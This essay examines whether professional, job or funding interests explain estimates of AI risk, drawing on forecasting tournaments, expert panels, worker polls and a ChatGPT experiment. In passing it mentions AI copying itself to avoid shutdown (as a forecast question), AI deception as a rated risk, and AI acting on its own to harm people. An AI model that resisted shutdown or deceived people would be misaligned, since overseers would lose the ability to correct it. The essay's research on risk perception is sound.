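People who answered the AI Impacts survey could type in a probability of extinction within seconds and never explain it. In forecasting studies, participants judge precisely defined events, are asked to write down their reasons, and sometimes argue for weeks before settling on a number. Many of these studies also include superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy. Most earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Superforecasters are usually generalists, so few are likely to depend on AI, or on fear of AI, for a living, which makes them a useful comparison group for people who do.

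### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) presented the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Just over half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and then in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded them for persuading others as well as for forecasting well.

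After months of debate, AI specialists and superforecasters still disagreed almost as much as before. The median AI specialist's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

Specialists in other dangers were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters. Nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe of that size by 2100 at 8%, twice the superforecasters' figure. A career interest in alarm could explain the gaps for both nuclear risk and AI, because nuclear specialists also benefit when people think their subject is important. Self-selection could explain both gaps too. But neither explains why the gap was so much wider for AI, where the specialists' figure was nearly six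 times the superforecasters'.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute project, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

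The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other online. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31. At the start, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the discussion.

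Each side could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of the arguments, which Field suspected in many sceptics, can't be the main reason for this gap. The participants also didn't expect the next few years to settle the matter. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds, such as whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. One of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Both groups also found it informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that participants expected to be influenced by the people around them.

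Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all valuable cognitive work by 2100 at about 90%. For a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

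The project also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for a million years. Someone who expected AI to seize power but leave billions of people alive could not count that outcome as a catastrophe. Both groups' estimates therefore leave out part of what people usually mean by p(doom).

Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so a salary from an AI company is unlikely to explain their low estimates. Self-interest might explain the worried group's estimates better. One reader commented on the institute's summary that safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. The institute mentions motivated reasoning as a possible reason why so much discussion changed so little. But the superforecasters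 also had a stake, because their reputation comes from a way of forecasting that the worried group was asking them to set aside.

The evidence for a difference in worldview is clearer. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and concluded that a less intelligent species does badly when a more intelligent one appears. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics didn't trust as a guide to the future.

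That last difference may come from the subject rather than the people. As another reader pointed out, anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. The institute suggests running a similar exercise on a different topic. If the worried participants trusted long arguments there too, even when they disliked the conclusions, attachment to a belief about AI would be a poor explanation for why they trust such arguments.

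The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the 20-point gap is weak evidence of how far typical AI specialists and typical superforecasters differ. To estimate that difference, we need larger groups that researchers didn't select by opinion, and a way to compare the gap between the groups with the spread within them.

### How much a profession can explain

Statisticians measure spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical member of a group is from the group's average. The total variance in a population of several groups is the sum of two parts:

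total variance = variance between the group averages + average variance within the groups

Suppose two professions of equal size give average risk estimates of 4% and 6%, and the standard deviation within each is 10 points. The overall average is 5%. Each profession's average is one point away from it, so the variance between groups is 1² = 1. The variance within groups is 10² = 100. The share of the variation that profession explains is

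1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

A guess of 5% for everybody would typically be off by about 10.05 points. Knowing each person's profession would reduce that to 10 points. For profession to explain half the variation, the two averages would have to be 20 points apart.

A difference this small can still be real. In a survey of 1,000 people from each profession, a two-point gap would be too large to put down to chance, but profession would explain only 1% of the variation.

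### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most direct comparison of professions comes from LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who have answered regular surveys since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

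Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on each forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20. The excess could easily be chance too, because the same people answered many of the questions, so a few unusual respondents could affect many comparisons. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the professions do not differ systematically, which they say casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI progress and company employees are enthusiastic.

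Individual experts disagreed a great deal. A quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 51% of the variation came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues didn't calculate how much of the variation profession explains, but it can't be more than 51%, because profession can only explain differences between people. It is probably far less, since so few comparisons were significant.

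The panel could still have missed modest differences. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 people from industry and 60 economists answered the second survey. If their true averages differed by two points, with the same 10-point spread as in the example above, a comparison this small would detect the difference only about one time in five. The industry group is also broad. Of the panel's 76 industry members, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so a difference confined to frontier AI companies might not show up in the group's median.

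The heads of those companies did stand out. Murphy and colleagues note that they publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, while the median expert expected slower progress. The executives may have exaggerated, or they may have known more than the panel. The comparison can't show which, partly because the executives were speaking to investors and the press, while the panelists were answering questthat the researchers intended to score.

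One of the panel's most quoted results needed correcting. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had instead asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened.

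The two numbers can differ even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening. They expect 90% of the panel to conclude that it happened if it does, and 10% to conclude the same if it doesn't. Their best prediction is then that 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26% of the panel will conclude that it happened.

The researchers used this roundabout question so that they could score the answers later. They corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so it is unclear which question the others were answering. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, replied that the mistake had no large effect on the main findings. That seems right for the comparison of professions, which relied on many other questions. Even on this question, misreadings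 would create a false difference between professions only if they were more common in some professions than in others.

### The panel's forecasts of catastrophe

Most of the 2025 questions were about how quickly AI would improve and spread. The panel turned to catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities for one related to AI:

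| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both rows give conditional estimates. Someone who accepted both, thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ruled out anything in between would put the overall chance by 2100 at 6%.

This question tests professional interest much better than one about self-driving taxis, but the institute gives only a single median for all the experts. Company staff might have answered 3% and policy researchers 15%, or everyone might have answered about 10%.

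People can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about the danger, so we can't tell which is more likely from the absence of professional differences in 2025. In the eight-week project, both sides were about 90% sure of very powerful AI by 2100, yet their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. The institute could answer the question by publishing the catastrophe forecasts by profession, ideally with frontier AI company staff as a separate group.

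The panel's superforecasters have changed their views considerably since the panel began. In the first three surveys, they expected less AI progress than the experts in 26% of comparisons and more in only 4%. For instance, they expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts expected 20%. By spring 2026, the pattern had partly reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Superforecasters had also raised their rating of AI's impact on society by 2040 almost twice as much as the experts had.

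The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. So superforecasters don't always expect little to happen. They may still think extinction very unlikely, since an accident that kills 50 people requires nothing unprecedented.

### Forecasts of the economy

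In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked similar groups how AI would affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In most of their analysis, they combine the AI company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

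Participants gave an overall forecast and then another on the assumption of rapid progress, meaning that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These were the median forecasts for annual economic growth:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
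| 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The groups almost agreed about the near future. They differed most about growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, for which the AI experts' median forecast was 5.3% a year and the economists' was 3.5%. That difference is substantial, because an economy doubles in about 13 years at the higher rate and about 20 at the lower. But it was smaller than the uncertainty within the typical economist's own forecast for the same period, which left a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 7%.

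Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them. They don't calculate the share of disagreement that profession explains, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For overall growth in the late 2040s, economists' individual forecasts had a standard deviation of about one point, and the AI experts' median was half a point higher than the economists'. If AI experts disagree among themselves as much as economists do, and we treat the medians as averages of two equal groups, the formula gives 0.25² / (0.25² + 1²). Profession would then explain about 6% of the disagreement, which is more than in the invented example but still very little.

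Economists disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Those who expected modest effects often pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Economists probably know that history better than engineers do, which could explain why the groups differ most when they have to assume that the technology works.

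The AI experts forecast faster growth than the economists did, but worse results for workers. Assuming rapid progress, they forecast 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%. They also expected workers to receive a smaller share of national income, 40% instead of 45%. Employees trying to reassure the public about their product would be unlikely to give such pessimistic forecasts, but nearly half of the AI experts worked in policy, so we can't attribute the pessimism to company staff.

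Economists and the public differed far more in their opinions about policy than in their forecasts. Only 14% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, although the two groups had fairly similar expectations about growth and employment. So the survey could detect a large difference between groups. The results also suggest that economists' training or values affect what they want governments to do about AI more than what they expect AI to do.

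The forecasts may be similar partly because of who took part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. People willing to spend a working day on economic forecasts probably share some habits of thought, whatever their profession. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for the economists' experience and region, but they had too few company and policy staff to do this for those groups. They therefore warn that the results for company and policy staff describe the people they recruited, not the wider professions.

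The survey's design may also have made the groups' forecasts more similar. The forecasting page displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues think participants may have relied on it too much. If an enthusiastic engineer and a sceptical economist both start from last year's growth rate and adjust it a little, their forecasts will differ less than their opinions do.

The small number of company employees is an even bigger limitation. With 27 of them and 69 economists, a true two-point difference in risk estimates, like the one in the example, would be statistically significant only about one time in seven. Growth forecasts also don't measure perceived danger, since someone could expect AI to make the economy grow by 5% a year and still fear that it will escape human control. The study is good evidence that these groups don't hold sharply opposed views about AI's economic effects,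 but it provides very little evidence on whether working at an AI company changes how dangerous people think AI is.

### A larger panel that asked about danger

MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a study with more people and more relevant questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated up to 24 risks over three rounds.

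The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. By contrast, LEAP's median expert gave a catastrophe only a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress.

The main reason is probably that the studies used different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, while LEAP's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Selection may also matter. Some of the participants in Saeri and colleagues' study nominated themselves, and all of them rated only the risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried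 about AI and especially about their own subject.

The paper gives no risk ratings by employer. It compares how vulnerable different sectors are, but these are industries that AI might harm, such as finance and national security, not the sectors the experts work in. A comparison by employer would be unreliable anyway, because 102 of the experts worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so if company staff were as likely as the other experts to rate each one, only about one to five of them rated any given risk.

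The Delphi method also makes professional differences harder to find. By the last round, participants had twice seen how everyone else had answered, so an engineer who initially disagreed with the academics might have moved towards them. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, and the first-round answers are better for testing whether employer has an effect, because the experts gave them before they knew what the others thought.

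## Do workers in jobs exposed to AI worry more?

The specialists in forecasting studies mostly chose careers in AI or related subjects, so their views about AI may have led them to their jobs. That is much less likely for a copywriter or payroll clerk who started work before ChatGPT was released. These workers' jobs are highly exposed to AI, but they aren't paid by AI companies or by donors worried about AI, so they are useful for testing whether a threatened job changes how people judge AI.

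### When self-interest affects political opinions

Older research suggests that working in a job exposed to AI will have a small effect on how much people worry about it. Around 1990, the political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed studies of American public opinion and concluded that material interests usually had little influence on people's policy views. The exceptions were mostly issues where the stakes were large and clear, such as property tax votes for homeowners.

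Workers could lose their whole income to AI, but it isn't clear yet which ones will. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed American adults. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI, 6% said they had moved into a role that AI created, and 9% said they had received a promotion linked to AI. The 3% is probably too low, because the poll left out people who had lost a job and were still looking for work.

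Before ChatGPT, political scientists expected workers whose jobs were at risk from automation to want more protection from the state. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews the evidence. Most of the studies it cites found that workers at higher risk gave more support to unemployment benefits or redistribution. Only a handful found the same for retraining, and others found no link or a negative one.

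Experiments have supported the theory even less. In a series of studies, Baobao Zhang told people about the risk of automation, sometimes for their own job. This changed their beliefs about the risk but not which policies they wanted. In a Spanish experiment, information about technological risk did not increase support for compensating workers, but it did increase support for slowing the technology down. The older correlations may therefore partly reflect other differences between workers, such as income, that affect both their jobs and their politics.

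*Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Heinrich and Witko, 2025) describes a similar experiment with AI. Some participants read news about how technology will affect routine work, others read news about how it will affect white-collar work that involves thinking, and a placebo group read neither. Heinrich and Witko expected news about job threats to increase support for regulation, especially among participants whose type of job was in the news.

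On average, participants responded only modestly to the news about AI, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly, in the direction that self-interest would predict. This fits Sears and Funk's conclusion, since people who understand a technology can see more clearly what they stand to lose. However, Heinrich and Witko couldn't assign knowledge at random, and people who know a lot about technology differ from others in many ways. People can also want AI regulated to protect their wages without believing that it threatens anyone's life.

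People may also care what happens to other workers. *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, a follow-up by Heinrich, Archer and Witko, concludes that the fate of workers, not of firms, shapes opinions about AI policy. A worker with a secure job who worries about colleagues could give the same poll answer as an insecure worker who worries only about their own income.

### What exposed workers said before AI spread

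The Pew Research Center asked American workers about AI in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Workers in the industries most exposed to AI were the least worried about how it would affect them. Kochhar reports that 32% of workers in information and technology thought AI would help them more than it hurt them over the next 20 years, while 11% thought it would hurt them more. Among all workers, the figures were 19% and 17%. In hospitality, services and the arts, 14% thought AI would help them more than it hurt them, and 40% weren't sure.

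The industries also differ in who works there, so this is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that exposure causes fear. Men were twice as likely as women to expect more help than harm (22% against 11%), and graduates and people with high incomes were also more optimistic. If one industry's workforce were 70% men and another's 30%, and industry had no effect on anyone's answer, 18.7% of workers in the first would still be optimists, compared with 14.3% in the second. Differences in sex alone could account for about 4 points of the 18-point gap between technology and hospitality, and differences in education and income could account for more.

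Industry is also a rough guide to exposure, because a bank employs cleaners and security guards, and a restaurant chain employs accountants. In December 2022, very few workers had seen what a language model could do with their own tasks.

The payroll company ADP found a similar pattern later, when more people had tried the technology. ADP Research Institute's *Linking generative AI exposure to worker sentiment* (2024) uses a survey of almost 35,000 private-sector workers in 18 countries. The researchers sorted industries into high and low exposure by their own judgement. They then looked at workers who thought AI would affect their job, and at how many of these expected it to replace some or most of what they do:

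| Industry | Exposure | Expect AI to replace some or most functions |
|---|---|---|
| IT and telecoms | High | 48% |
| Arts and culture | High | 56% |
| Health care | Low | 53% |
| Retail, catering and leisure | Low | 61% |

Arts workers and IT workers both do work that AI imitates well, but the arts workers were 8 points more likely to expect replacement. This may be because IT workers know better where the tools fail, or because the two groups earn their money differently. A programmer can use AI to write more software for the same employer, while an illustrator's client can use AI to avoid hiring an illustrator. The survey can't separate these explanations. ADP also didn't ask about occupation, so its arts workers include box-office staff as well as illustrators.

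### Whether the pattern still holds

Since then workers have become more worried, and graduates have become as worried as everyone else. The polling company Gallup has regularly asked American workers whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, the share who worried stayed between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021, then reached 22% in 2023. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that it was 20% in 2025 and 27% in 2026.

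Most of the increase in worry between 2021 and 2023 came from college graduates. HR Dive reports that the share of college-educated workers who worried rose from 8% to 20% over that period. Earlier machines had mainly threatened routine work, but language models could write reports and computer code. The workers whose exposure had risen most therefore also became more worried. This is better evidence than a comparison of industries, because the sex and income of graduates as a group can't have changed much in two years. Publicity could have had the same effect, though, since newspapers ran many stories about chatbots passing law exams.

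A large international survey published in 2026 found that white-collar workers were more worried than manual workers about losing their jobs to AI. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) analyses answers from 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Among white-collar workers, 40.4% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 28.8% of manual and service workers. Jacobs notes that researchers also score white-collar occupations as the most exposed to AI. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind supported the survey.

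The pooled figures partly reflect differences between countries. The Indian sample came from people with internet access and was 84% white-collar, compared with 65% to 71% elsewhere, and Indians were also more concerned about automation. Based on the sample sizes, Indians made up roughly 29% of the white-collar workers but only 15% of the manual and service workers. If Indians in both groups were 30 points more likely than other workers to expect replacement, that would account for about 4 points of the nearly 12-point gap, leaving the rest unexplained.

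Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of American workers that the advocacy group ran with the polling company Ipsos, suggests the opposite. Of those earning less than $50,000, 10% thought AI would replace their job altogether, compared with 5% of high earners. Among graduates, 46% thought AI would help them and improve their job, while 19% of workers with a high school education did.

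The results of the two surveys may conflict less than they seem to. An accountant can expect AI to improve the job next year and still think replacement "somewhat likely" within ten years. That accountant would count as worried in a survey that asks about replacement over a decade, but might not in one that makes people choose between help and replacement. The share of workers who count as worried depends just as much on the wording. Early in 2026, Gallup found that 18% of American employees thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, but in most of its surveys only 3% to 4% have called this very likely.

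Young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen, and their opinions about AI have changed faster than those of older adults. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The increase was 8 points among people aged 30 to 49 and 3 points among those aged 50 to 64. But adults under 30 started from a lower level, so by 2026 their views were about the same as those of people aged 30 to 64. The question was about jobs in the whole country, so the answers don't show how many people feared for their own.

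White-collar workers seem to have become more aware that they could lose their jobs to AI, though many still expect to benefit from it first. It is therefore no longer safe to say, as Kochhar could in 2023, that workers in exposed jobs feel less at risk.

### Exposure, felt threat and use

Exposure scores rate what AI could do in a job, but how threatened workers feel depends on what they know about AI and their employer. Using AI is different from both, because a worker can have a highly exposed job and never use it. In the Groundwork poll, 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

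Workers' expectations about AI only loosely match expert scores of how exposed their jobs are. In a representative British survey, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, found that 24% of workers expected to lose from AI at work and 10% expected to gain. These expectations correlated with the exposure scores, but education, sex, age and employment sector also mattered. Some of the mismatch is presumably due to flaws in the scores, which are inconsistent with one another. Workers may also know things that no score includes, such as whether their clients insist on dealing with a person.

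Seniority is an even weaker predictor of who feels threatened. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) measures four kinds of felt threat among about 2,050 people, including loss of control over one's work and loss of status. It reports the share of variation that lies between groups, which is the quantity in the formula for comparing professions. Role level explained 2% of the variation in fear for one's status and 1% or less of the variation in the other three threats. Years of experience explained less than 1% of the variation in each of the four. Managers and junior staff can have similar exposure to AI, so these results don't test the effect of exposure directly, but they show that workers' worries vary a great deal within every level of seniority.

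People who see AI in use at work tend to be more worried. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of American workers who thought they would probably lose their job to technology within five years rose from 15% in 2025 to 18%, and was 23% among those whose employer had adopted AI. They had some reason to worry. Among organisations with at least 10,000 employees, workers at those that had adopted AI reported cuts slightly more often than expansion (33% against 30%), while workers at those that hadn't reported expansion far more often than cuts (36% against 23%). AI may not have caused the cuts, since a company that is short of money might both dismiss staff and buy software to replace them.

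In a separate analysis of four surveys between 2023 and early 2026, Gallup found that frequent users of AI were more afraid of losing their jobs, except where managers had introduced the technology in a well-structured way. Workers may therefore be responding to what their employer does with AI as well as to what AI can do. Gallup writes that using AI raises anxiety, but job exposure could cause both, since people in the most exposed jobs also have the most reasons to use AI.

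### A test for motivated reasoning

*Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), using Pew's December 2022 survey, found that 71% of employed respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves. This difference would fit the idea that workers avoid unpleasant conclusions about themselves, but it doesn't prove bias, because workers who expect AI to transform some jobs but not their own may be right.

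Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, therefore looked at whether the difference changed with experience of AI. Among people who rarely used AI, those who expected it to have a major impact on workers generally were 39 percentage points more likely than the rest to expect one on themselves. Among heavy users, the difference was 51 points. The results were almost the same (40 and 50 points) after Ford reweighted the light users to match the heavy users in age, income, education, sex, industry and other traits.

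Ford argues that if heavy users were reassuring themselves that AI can't do their job, their experience should have weakened the link between the two beliefs. The link was stronger instead, which he takes as evidence against motivated reasoning. But he treats expecting a "major impact" as a worry, and a worker who expected AI to double their salary would also have given that answer. His measure of heavy use is also a problem. It covers the 35% of workers who used AI several times a day or almost constantly, and two weeks after ChatGPT's release, that must have included a lot of map apps and film recommendations. The study shows that people who noticed AI around them expected it to affect them personally, but it provides little evidence about whether they feared it.

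### Using ChatGPT in an experiment

People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so Haslberger and colleagues assigned its use at random. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 British adults of working age who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 not to. The tasks were to improve a badly written, hostile email about a dispute at work, judge which of two texts on universal basic income was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The survey took a median of 28 minutes, and the top 10% of each group won a bonus.

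Afterwards everyone answered the same questions. The table gives the share of the group without ChatGPT who agreed with each statement, or thought it likely, and how the other group differed:

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | Difference with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI, software or a robot will replace me within five years | 19.1% | −2.7 points |
| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | +0.2 |
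| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 |

The changes in the two statements about losing a job could be due to chance. For replacement by a machine, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 2, so the experiment is good evidence that half an hour with ChatGPT did not make people much more afraid for their jobs. The other four changes are too large to attribute to chance.

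The averages hide some opposite changes among people with and without degrees. Among those without a degree, 6% feared losing their job for lack of technological skill without ChatGPT, and 14% did with it. Among graduates, the share fell from 11% to 8%. The less educated may have realised that rivals who were good with AI could outperform them. Fear of being replaced by AI itself did not split this way.

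Participants who used ChatGPT also placed themselves 0.33 points further left on an eleven-point political scale, and their support for government training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants came to expect gains for themselves and losses for others, and wanted the government to help those who would lose. Self-interest would not easily explain that, though the increases in support for unemployment benefits and a job guarantee were small and only marginally significant.

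Fear of AI may have fallen because participants learned something reassuring, since those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about AI's limitations when describing their priorities in their own words. Or they may have felt grateful to a tool that had just helped them win a bonus. The sample was two-thirds men and nearly four-fifths graduates. Everyone in it had tried ChatGPT or at least opened an account, so people who avoid AI might react differently.

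The experiment also took place when ChatGPT could edit an email but couldn't do a day's work unaided. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, acknowledges that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more capable and it becomes clearer who wins and who loses. This helps reconcile the experiment with Gallup's surveys. People can find out what AI can do for them in half an hour, but after a year of using it at work they may also find out what their employer plans to do with it.

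### Does fear for one's job become fear of catastrophe?

Many Americans now worry both that AI will harm people and that it will affect jobs. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that many were concerned about jobs. These totals don't show whether the same people hold both fears.

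The British experiment asked the same people about AI's threat to humanity and to their own jobs. In the group that didn't use ChatGPT, about 49% agreed that AI seriously threatens humanity, but only 19% thought a machine was likely to take their job within five years. Even if that entire 19% also saw a threat to humanity, they would be less than two-fifths of the people who did. Fear for one's own job can therefore explain only part of the concern about humanity, since most of the people who were concerned didn't think a machine was likely to take their job in that time.

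People who expect to lose their jobs could still be more likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. If 70% of them did and 44% of everyone else did, the total would also be 49%. To show whether the two fears are related, researchers would need to publish the answers to one question broken down by the answers to the other.

But the experiment did show that fear for humanity can change without fear for one's job. After using ChatGPT, participants were 10 points less likely to see a threat to humanity, while their expectation of losing their own job hardly changed. If their fear for humanity were mainly an expression of worry about their jobs, that expectation should have clearly fallen too.

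Jacobs similarly found that personal and social worries did not always go together, although the survey's questions about society covered jobs, the economy and politics rather than extinction. In India, workers who used AI at work rated the threat to their own job 0.28 standard deviations higher than other workers did, but rated the threat to society 0.17 standard deviations lower. Across the four countries, people who valued work mainly for its status were more worried about their own jobs and less worried about society. People who worked mainly for the money were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

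Education and income also seem to affect the two kinds of worry differently. In the Groundwork poll, two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, and this share was consistent across education and income levels. Graduates and high earners were much more optimistic only when asked about their own jobs. The British experiment asked about the threat to humanity. Among people who hadn't used ChatGPT, 48% of graduates saw a serious threat, compared with 51% of people without a degree.

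Differences between men and women can be mistaken for differences between jobs. PsyPost describes a study of 3,049 Americans and Canadians which found that women see AI as riskier than men do. To test whether general caution partly explained this, the researchers also asked participants to choose between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000. If a poll found that secretaries worried more than electricians about both unemployment and extinction, the gap might reflect sex rather than occupation, because most secretaries are women and most electricians are men. A fair comparison would match secretaries with women in less exposed jobs.

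Age provides a simpler check, because most people over 65 have retired and can't lose a job to AI. If concern about AI came mainly from threatened workers, this group should be the least concerned. McClain and Park found that people over 65 were the least likely age group to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (63% did), but the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (59%).

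## Does the source of funding predict risk estimates?

Many of the researchers whom journalists quote about AI risk take money from AI companies or from donors who fear AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether this funding changes their risk estimates. The best evidence on the funding effect, the tendency of research to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for it, comes from medicine.

### The funding effect in medicine

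Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviews 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so chance is an unlikely explanation. At that ratio, if half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of the manufacturer's studies would too. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers rated the evidence for this as low quality.

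On most standard checks, the company studies were as good as the others, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Careless methods therefore don't explain the difference. But the company studies' conclusions matched their own results less often.

Sponsors can influence research at stages that those checks don't cover. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry. Of those projects, 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Every one of them could have been honest and well run. Sponsors can also influence how a study is designed. In most of the industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview, the company tested its drug against a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose,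 so the trial could not show that a competitor's drug was better. Some companies also published reports that differed from their original trial plans.

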